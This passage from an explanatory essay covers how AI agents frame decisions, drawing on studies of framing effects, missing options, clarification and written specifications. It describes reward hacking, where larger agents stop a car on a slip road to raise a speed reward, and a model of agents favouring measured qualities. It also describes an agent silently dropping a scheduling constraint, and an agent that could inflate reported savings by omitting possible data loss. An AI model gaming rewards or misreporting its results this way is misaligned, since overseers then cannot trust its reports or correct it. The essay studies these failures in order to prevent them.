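The models' preference for GPT-5's options is striking, but Choi and colleagues call the comparison descriptive rather than causal. The two groups of options belonged to different dilemmas, and the researchers had filtered GPT-5's options before using them. The first row is stronger evidence about missing options. People preferred one of the new options about six times in ten, regardless of who had written them, so a test offering only the original two would have recorded many choices that people would rather not have made.

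Models can supply missing options when asked. Choi and colleagues prompted GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen 3.5 122B to write a compromise or reframe the conflict for the same dilemmas the human writers were given. Judges generally preferred the models' alternatives, although these were sometimes less practical. An agent that receives a two-way question in ordinary use gets no such instruction, and the experiment did not test whether it would look for a third option unprompted.

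Adding options can also make decisions less accurate. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, studied Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option on a list. They added a single irrelevant option, such as a news topic on a list of banking requests. The added option received almost no probability, but it typically changed the odds between the right answer and its main rival by a factor of about 1.2. Part of that change is close to the model's ordinary variation between runs. With 255 options on the list, most of them irrelevant, the factor was about 2.8, and accuracy fell from 85.3% to 81.4%.

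Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each option almost eliminated the effect, but the model then chose the right answer 8.7 percentage points less often. Jev sorts text into categories and does not plan or act, so an agent might behave differently. The result is a reason for an agent to add only options that could plausibly be best.

### Assumptions taken from the question

Users also put assumptions into their questions, and an agent that accepts one may never consider the alternatives. In *Framing QA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) built 54,756 questions from 756 situations in law, finance, medicine and household robotics. In one situation, a user wants to bring a small claim against a national chain whose local shop has closed, and asks whom to name in the case. The right category for this question is "courts". A misleading version asks whether it is a consumer question, given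 the user's dissatisfaction with the closed shop. The user is dissatisfied, but doesn't need help with that.

The tests covered nine open models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions that suggested an answer without adding a premise.

| Model | Question suggests the right answer | Question suggests a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 87.9% | 27.5% |
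| Mistral 24B | 73.7% | 54.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 89.5% | 29.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81.6% | 47.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.4% | 34.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.3% | 61.0% |

In each family, the larger model did much better when the suggestion was wrong but worse when it was right, which implies that some of the smaller model's success came from agreeing with the question. For Llama, the gap between the two columns was 50 points for the smaller model and 6 for the larger one.

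When a misleading premise came with a neutral question, every model chose the right answer at least 67% of the time. When the question contained the premise and also suggested the wrong answer, accuracy fell to between 35% and 59%. This suggests that mentioning a misleading fact is less risky when a user asks an open question than when they ask the model to confirm a conclusion.

Kim and colleagues emphasise a stricter measure, which counts a situation as a success only if the model answers every version correctly. The best model succeeded in 35% of situations with multiple-choice questions, and strict scores on yes-or-no questions were at or near zero. The measure is severe because each situation had more than 50 yes-or-no versions. A model that answered each of 54 versions correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, would pass only 6% of situations. The models also had to answer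 without first working through the problem, and none was a leading commercial model.

### A pedestrian outside the crosswalk

In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night and away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. Its design made no allowance for pedestrians who crossed outside a crosswalk, and this omission contributed to her death.

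The software therefore had the data it needed but no suitable state to represent it. Each time it reclassified her, it also discarded her earlier positions when predicting where she would go, so it did not detect that she was steadily crossing its path. It identified the danger of a collision only 1.2 seconds before impact.

The omission was one of several causes. The Board found that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also criticised Uber's risk assessment and its supervision of operators. A better frame would have given the car more time to react, and an attentive operator might have made up for the bad frame.

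Investigators could reconstruct from the car's records what its software had and had not represented. The PocketOS deletion described earlier is more recent and involved a language-model agent, but the public account does not show what that agent had left out.

### Whether more capable models leave out less

A more capable model might notice more of what matters, or it might pursue an incomplete goal more effectively. There is evidence for both.

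Larger models resisted wrong suggestions better in the experiments by Kim and colleagues. But size did not reliably help models formulate a problem themselves. Je-Gal and colleagues gave five task descriptions to GPT-4o and the smaller Gemma 3 27B, and counted how often each model produced correct and complete states, actions and rewards. The table shows the results for the three tasks that were not standard exercises, each attempted 20 times.

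| Task | Gemma alone | GPT-4o alone | Gemma, in steps | GPT-4o, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wireless network | 55% | 80% | 95% | 100% |
| Drone delivery | 40% | 35% | 55% | 80% |
| Stock control | 60% | 65% | 85% | 100% |

Working in steps helped both models, and on every task the smaller model working in steps beat the larger one working alone. These models are now old, but the software around a model still makes a large difference. In the tests by Wang, Liu and colleagues, switching from one program for running agents to another raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 85.0 to 93.6 and lowered GLM-5.3-Flash's from 63.2 to 34.4.

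*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) provides evidence that capable agents exploit omissions. It trained agents of different sizes on nine flawed rewards. In one simulation, an agent drove a car joining a motorway. The real gowas a short average journey time, but the reward was the average speed of traffic. Smaller models merged as intended, but larger ones stopped the car on the slip road because merging would have slowed the many cars already on the motorway. This raised the average speed, but the stopped car never reached its destination. In some experiments, behaviour changed abruptly once a model was large enough, so tests on smaller models would have given no warning.

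Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that the problem will get worse as agents gain tools. Their agent divides a limited amount of effort between qualities that its evaluators measure and qualities they don't. It gives each quality the following weight:

Measured: λ × evaluators' weight + (1 − λ) × true weight

Unmeasured: (1 − λ) × true weight

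λ (lambda) is the extent to which the agent works for its score rather than for the real goal. Suppose two qualities matter equally, evaluators measure only one and give it its true weight, and each quality grows with the square root of the effort spent on it. The agent should divide its effort evenly. At λ = 0.5, it spends 80% on the measured quality, and at λ = 0.1, it spends 55%.

The number of tools matters because evaluators have to check how each tool works and how it works with the others. If every pair matters, 10 tools require 55 checks and 100 tools require 5,050. Evaluators who can manage five checks per tool would cover 91% of the checks for 10 tools, but 10% for 100 tools.

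The conclusion depends on two assumptions that may not hold. The first is that each interaction needs its own check, but a single test can cover many interactions. Restoring a file from a backup, for example, tests the storage, the permissions and the copying program together. The second is that λ stays the same. A model that understands the real goal better, and has been trained to care about it, would have a lower λ and neglect the unmeasured qualities less.

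Both effects can occur in the same agent. Suppose a weaker storage agent overlooks something important in 20% of its tasks, at an average cost of $10,000. A stronger agent does so in 5% of its tasks, but at an average cost of $100,000, because it finds larger savings and applies them to more systems. The stronger agent overlooks something a quarter as often, but its expected loss per task is $5,000, compared with $2,000 for the weaker one.

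Each experiment measures either how often agents misread a problem or how much damage a flawed framing does, but not both. Wang, Liu and colleagues recorded how often agents misread a problem, but nobody acted on the results. The motorway simulation measured the damage from a flawed reward that the researchers had written, so a more perceptive agent had no chance to correct it. The evidence that capable models leave out less is strongest when the missing detail is in the client's brief or the client would supply it if asked. It is much weaker for things that nobody thinks to mention. In those cases, what an agent has the power to do matters more than how well it reads instructions. For example, if the stronger storage agent could move data but not delete it, most of its omissions would cost far less than $100,000.

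## Whether a frame can be checked before the agent acts

Before a storage agent deletes the backups, it can test the frame that led to that decision by rewording the problem, changing what the problem contains, or consulting someone who knows more. Each check exposes some of the three frame errors (redescription, merging and omission) and misses others.

### Running equivalent versions of the problem

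An invariance test gives an agent several equivalent versions of a problem and counts how often its answer changes. Zhang and colleagues, who found that gain and loss wording changed about a third of models' advice, scored each pair of answers in two ways:

C = 1 if the two answers differ, and 0 if they match

R = 1 if one answer is "yes" and the other is "no", and 0 otherwise

The average of C is the rate of category changes, and the average of R is the rate of direct reversals. A test that used only R would have missed nearly all the changes, because most of them were to or from "uncertain".

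The rate of change also needs a baseline, because a model may answer the same prompt differently on different runs. Zhang and colleagues found that answers disagreed 34% of the time between wordings, which is striking only because repeats of the same wording disagreed 7% of the time.

The gap between two such rates can understate the effect of wording. Suppose the storage agent deletes the backups in a share p of runs under one wording and a share q under another. The rates of disagreement are:

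Different wordings: p × (1 − q) + q × (1 − p)

Same wording, averaged over the two: p × (1 − p) + q × (1 − q)

If an agent chooses deletion with probability p under one wording and q under another, and its answers are independent, then answers to different wordings disagree more often than repeated answers to the same wording, by (p − q)² on average. If p is 90% and q is 60%, the wording shifts the deletion rate by 30 points, but disagreement rises only from 33% to 42%. Comparing p and q directly is therefore better for an agent with noisy answers.

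Some recent models do well on tests of this kind. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) reworded the phrases that expressed a value in descriptions of clinical decisions, and gave each version ten times to Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On average, fewer than 9% of choices differed from the model's usual choice, which was statistically indistinguishable from the 3% for exact repeats. The experiment also included versions that reversed the value, which is a useful control because a model that ignored the phrase would pass the paraphrase test.

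### Reducing the effect of wording

Zhang and colleagues tested a remedy for framing effects. If a user mentions a 60% chance of success, the system adds the 40% chance of failure and presents both in a standard form before the model answers. Across 32 situations and three models, this reduced how often answers changed category from 34.2% to 6.7%, about the rate for exact repeats of a prompt. Instructing the model to look past the wording reduced it only to 22.8%.

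The remedy works partly because it leaves little difference between the two prompts that could influence the model. But it needs information that has a standard form, such as a probability, so it can't be applied to a phrase like "a contested idea".

Hwang and colleagues developed a method for looser kinds of framing. It alters the model's hidden state, the numbers the model computes on the way to an answer, without retraining the model. They first recorded the hidden state while the model described the values behind its decisions, and measured how the state shifted when an option became more vivid or urgent. As the model reads a new dilemma, their program pushes the hidden state towards the stated values and removes the part associated with vividness and urgency. They also prompt the model to let its core values guide it.

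The table shows how many decisions flipped when Hwang and colleagues reframed a dilemma.

| Model | No remedy | Instruction to be objective | Hwang and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.6% | 50.7% | 13.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 21.9% | 52.3% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.3% | 53.1% | 21.1% |

A model that chose at random would flip half the time, so the instruction may have just made these small models' choices erratic. The method's results are better, but some of the reframed dilemmas also changed the facts, so a model could lower its flip rate by ignoring a change it should have noticed. The method also requires access to the model's internal workings, which customers of a closed model do not have.

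Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, did retrain their models, six small open ones. They first asked each model for the probability of an event, such as a student dropping out, from the evidence alone. They then added the costs of each kind of mistake and asked for a decision, using eight framings that included insurance, betting and trading. The model should take the protective act when the probability is at least:

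p* = c_FP ÷ (c_FP + c_FN)

Here c_FP is the cost of acting when the event does not happen, and c_FN is the cost of failing to act when it does. For the storage agent, the event is somebody needing the data, and the protective act is moving the backups. Moving them needlessly gives up $3,000, and deleting them when somebody needs them costs $997,000 more than moving them would. The threshold is therefore 3,000 ÷ 1,000,000, or 0.3%, the same break-even chance as before.

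Before training, the models often acted against their own stated probabilities, or changed those probabilities when they saw the costs. Yamin and colleagues trained them to keep their original estimate and choose the action that followed from it. The models became substantially more coherent. In many cases the improvement carried over to subjects and framings that were not in the training, which suggests that the models learned more than the phrasings they were trained on.

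In a second exercise, Yamin and colleagues replaced one or both costs with an irrelevant sentence of similar length. The models learned to name the missing cost and decline to decide, but got worse at problems with nothing missing. Using one model to check for missing costs and another to make the decisions gave the best overall accuracy in five of six cases. This training catches only a narrow kind of omission. For example, a storage agent trained this way might ask what losing the data would cost, but only if the problem already mentioned that somebody might need it.

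### Why a consistent answer can still be wrong

A storage agent that never considers whether the company needs its data will give the same wrong answer however the question is worded. Invariance tests can therefore expose errors of redescription, but not errors of merging or omission. A failed test is more informative than a passed one, because it shows that the agent either has no settled preference between the options or is responding to something other than the facts.

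In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) found that training can make a model more consistent without improving its judgement. They had a small Gemma model write competing arguments about dilemmas from classic novels, and rewarded the arguments that the model itself judged better. After training, reversing the order of two options changed the model's verdict in 6.6% of difficult moral scenarios, down from 14.3%. But the model accepted the framing of users' requests for advice more often, in 7.5% of cases, up from 5.2%, and its accuracy at identifying the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

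These losses are small, but a larger one appeared when De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues gave the untrained model four worked examples instead. Order then changed only 2.1% of its verdicts, but the model accepted the user's framing in 29% of cases. A developer who measured only the effect of order would have chosen the examples.

### Splitting outcomes and adding new ones

A refinement test changes what the frame contains. By the standard discussed earlier, a frame is detailed enough if no further detail would change the choice. A tester cannot try every detail but can work out how large an omission would have to be to change the choice.

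If the storage agent considers only the bill, deleting the backups is $3,000 better than moving them. Suppose the tester adds a loss of L dollars that can occur only after a deletion. Moving the backups becomes the better choice if the chance of that loss is above 3,000 ÷ L.

| Possible loss | Chance at which the choice flips |
|---|---|
| $30,000 | 10% |
| $100,000 | 3% |
| $1,000,000 | 0.3% |
| $10,000,000 | 0.03% |

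The agent can now ask whether deleting company data could carry a 0.3% chance of a million-dollar loss, even if it hasn't thought of a lawsuit. Experience is unlikely to rule that out, because the agent would need about 1,000 similar deletions without such a loss to be 95% confident that the chance was below 0.3%.

An agent can split an outcome into more specific ones to test whether its frame merges possibilities that should be kept separate. In an earlier example, the storage agent split "data needed" into three reasons the data might be needed. Its estimate of the probability that the data would be needed rose from 0.2% to 0.4%, and it switched from deleting the backups to moving them. The switch could mean that the original frame was too coarse, or only that a longer list made the event seem more likely.

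To find out, the tester can keep the total at 0.2% and let only the losses differ:

| Reason for needing the data | Chance | Loss | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit | 0.05% | $6,000,000 | $3,000 |
| Audit | 0.1% | $200,000 | $200 |
| Outage | 0.05% | $100,000 | $50 |

Deleting is now worth $8,000 − $3,250 = $4,750, so the agent should still move the backups. The merged outcome understated the average loss, which is $1,625,000 instead of $1 million. If the loss were $1 million in all three cases, deleting would still be worth $6,000, and the decision would have flipped only because the list was longer.

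A refinement test needs a control too, since irrelevant additions can affect a model's choice. The tester can add a cost that is the same for both acts, such as office rent. If the agent's choice changes, it is reacting to the addition itself.

Refinement tests can reveal that a frame has merged or omitted outcomes, but only if the tester thinks of the right split or addition. The $3,000 margin helps the tester judge how worrying an unknown loss would be, but not whether one exists.

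### Comparing several small worlds

Adding details one at a time leaves the frame's original assumptions in place. French (2017), in *Cynefin*, discusses analysing several small worlds side by side when people disagree too much about a probability or a value for a single analysis to settle much. The decision-maker sets the disputed probabilities or values differently in each world and calculates expected utilities within it. Some options may do well in most worlds or badly in all of them. People then debate the results, usually without combining them into one score.

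Here are three small worlds for the storage agent, with invented figures. The third includes a 20% chance that a regulator will fine the company $50,000 for keeping old customer records.

| Small world | Chance of needing the data | Value of deleting | Value of moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet year | 0.1% | $7,000 | $5,000 |
| Dispute with a customer | 5% | −$42,000 | $5,000 |
| Strict privacy regulator | 0.1% | $7,000 | −$5,000 |

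Neither act is best in all three worlds. The third also includes a drawback of keeping data that was missing from the earlier tables, and it brings up another option, which is to ask a lawyer which records the company must keep and which it must delete.

French identifies several difficulties. Without a common scale, a score of 10 in one world may not mean the same as a 10 in another. People may also find it hard to judge what they would believe in a world they consider impossible. And unlike Savage's small worlds, a set of scenarios is not meant to cover everything that could happen. The method can expose omissions by making people question different assumptions, but anything nobody imagines will be missing from every world.

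### Showing people the paths not taken

Someone other than the agent may notice at once what a frame omits. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a teacher who asks an agent for the price of aquarium tickets for a school trip. The agent assumes that every pupil lives in the state and returns the residents' price. Only the teacher knows that the difference between residents and non-residents matters for this trip. The teacher checks the price against the website, finds that it matches, and has to pay a surcharge on arrival.

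Their remedy is a display of the choices an agent made, the alternatives it could have chosen, and the results of each. They tested it on 48 people who knew some statistics. Each person considered two questions, such as whether having children affects the rate of extramarital affairs, and stated a belief before and after seeing analyses described as the work of an AI. For one question, they saw a single analysis, which the researchers had chosen because its result was the highest or lowest of nine defensible ones. For the other, they saw three analyses or all nine. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues measured how much the results influenced people with this formula:

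weight of advice = (final belief − initial belief) ÷ (displayed result − initial belief)

Seeing several analyses lowered the weight people gave to extreme results by about 0.28, where 0 means ignoring a result and 1 means adopting it completely. Their final beliefs were also closer to the middle of the nine results. They spent over two minutes longer reviewing the analyses and found the task more demanding. Showing nine analyses instead of three made little further difference.

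People rarely thought of alternatives unaided. When asked what they would try next, only six suggested a specific change to the analysis. This is a good reason to show users alternatives instead of relying on them to ask.

The benefit may be smaller in ordinary use, because the study compared several results with one deliberately extreme result. The alternatives also came from human experts, so the study did not test whether an agent could produce a good set. Nine analyses of the same data also share any omission in it.

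Path maps are designed for review after an agent has finished, which is too late to prevent a deletion. The storage agent would have to show its possible plans before acting, including what each would save and which steps nobody could undo.

### Building the problem in conversation

People may not know what they want until they see a proposal. *Let's Have a Conversation* (Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin, 2026) studied this with a simplified version of a real problem, choosing start times for ten schools in San Francisco. Each school could start at one of three times, which gives 59,049 possible schedules. Language models played 436 parents, principals and officials, who each had a hidden scoring rule but were told to talk like an ordinary person.

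| Form of interaction | Simulated users who got a best possible schedule |
|---|---|
| One exchange | 16.7% |
| One exchange, with the user told to share everything | 26.3% |
| Conversation | 65.1% |

The conversations averaged about 6.5 turns. They helped even users who expressed themselves precisely, because a proposed schedule could reveal a drawback they had not thought to mention.

Conversations with real people would probably help less than the simulated ones. The simulated users had a tool that showed when they had reached a best possible schedule, while real people have to decide for themselves when to stop. The hidden scores depended only on one school's start time, the number of pupils starting together and the disruption to current schedules. The agent's tools already covered all three, so the experiment did not test whether conversation would reveal a concern that its designers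 had missed.

In one conversation, an agent that wrote its own code offered to see what would happen if some schools had no start time. The simulated principal agreed to continue, and the agent exempted one school from the rule that every school must have a start time, an error the user was unlikely to notice. Drossman and colleagues prevented this in another agent by giving it a fixed set of tools that could not remove the rule. That agent found a best possible schedule in 65.1% of conversations, compared with 54.8% for the one that wrote code.

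### When a question is worth asking

An agent can also ask someone about a particular gap. In an earlier example, finding out whether the backups belonged to a live project was worth up to $1,400 to the storage agent. It should therefore ask a person who it expects will know, as long as the time they spend answering is worth less than that.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes a system that applies this rule. The system simulates what would happen if it asked first, and what would happen if it acted and the user then corrected it. On ambiguous questions and household planning tasks, it succeeded more often than the alternatives while asking fewer questions. For a deletion, the second simulation must account for the user being unable to recover the data, which makes asking first more valuable.

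Whether a question is worth asking also depends on what else the person could be doing. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers several tasks that share one person's attention. If an agent searches for an answer itself, the person is free to help with another task, and if it asks, it can work on something else while it waits. *LHAW* (2026) concludes that current agents lack reliable ways to notice missing information and to ask only when the answer is worth the interruption.

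Across 700 underspecified software tasks, *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that information about errors was most strongly associated with success, followed by details of the implementation and the computing environment. Abstract statements of the goal contributed less. For storage, the equivalent would be to ask who last restored a backup before asking about the company's priorities.

A specific question can fill only a gap that the agent has noticed. An open question, such as "Could anyone regret losing these files?", can reveal a lawsuit that the agent had never considered. Open questions take more effort to answer, so an agent should save them for acts that are hard to reverse.

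### Writing the problem down

A written specification can settle some of these matters before any request arrives. Park (2026), in *Agentic Problem Frames*, proposes giving each agent a job description with five parts. Here is how one might look for the storage agent:

| Part | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Mission | Lower storage costs without losing data the company may need |
| Workplace | The backup system, the billing system and the records team |
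| Scope | May move files, but may not delete them without approval |
| Operational context | Retention rules, current legal disputes and past restorations |
| Evaluation method | Test that the moved files open, then ask the records team to confirm the result |

Park builds on work by the software engineers Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave, who separated what a machine does from what its users want to happen in the world. Sending a signal to a lift is something the machine does, while the lift's safe arrival is what people want. The two are connected by this condition:

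specification + knowledge of the world → requirement

Writing out a frame's assumptions can expose an omission. An agent told to "delete files over seven years old" will keep everything the company needs only if the company needs nothing that old. Once somebody writes down that assumption, the records team can dispute it. But a false assumption that everybody accepts will still pass the check.

Park illustrates the job description with a travel assistant and an equipment manager, but has not tested either in practice and is looking for partners to do so. The proposal is a reasonable checklist, but there is no evidence yet that it prevents errors.

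### Who should have authority over the frame

A user, a developer and an agent may each want to frame the same problem differently. Users have a strong claim to choose the frame because they know things nobody else does, like where the teacher's pupils live. They may also reject a frame that other people impose. According to Drossman and colleagues, an earlier plan to change school hours in Boston failed because the people it affected felt excluded. But users miss errors too, and their choices affect others, as when the schedule that suits one principal also sets the hours of nine other schools.

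Park argues that the developer or manager in charge of the system should answer for it. When an agent fails, Park would ask whether somebody gave it enough authority, information and clear criteria for success, which puts responsibility on a person who can correct the specification. Park also says that whoever carries out a task should not approve the result. But Park accepts that no one can complete an agent's specification in advance, because requests are often vague. The developer of a general storage agent knows nothing about a particular company's lawsuits.

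The agent may have the most information. It might have read a letter threatening legal action that neither the user nor the developer has seen, and it can compare more options than they have time to consider. But an agent that controls the frame can appear to succeed by changing the problem. If the storage agent leaves out the possible loss of data, the calculated value of deletion rises from −$12,000 to $8,000, though the company is no better off. An agent rewarded for its reported savings would have an incentive to do this. The agent that exempted a school from its start time did so through a modelling error, not self-interest, but the case shows how easily a user could approve such a change without understanding it.

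It makes sense to treat additions to a frame differently from removals, because an unnecessary addition usually takes up some attention or makes the agent too cautious, while a removal can hide a serious loss. An agent could therefore be allowed to add states and options as long as it reports them, but need permission to remove an outcome or relax a rule. The fixed tools in the school experiment kept the agent from dropping the rule about start times, but they would also have kept it from adding a concern they did not cover, such as a bus that two schools share.

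Additions to the frame also need some scrutiny, because an agent could list five reasons to delete the backups and none to keep them. If the agent finds the lawyer's letter, it should add the lawsuit to the frame without waiting for permission. But the company should decide whether saving an extra $3,000 justifies the risk of losing a million, even if the agent knows more about the facts.
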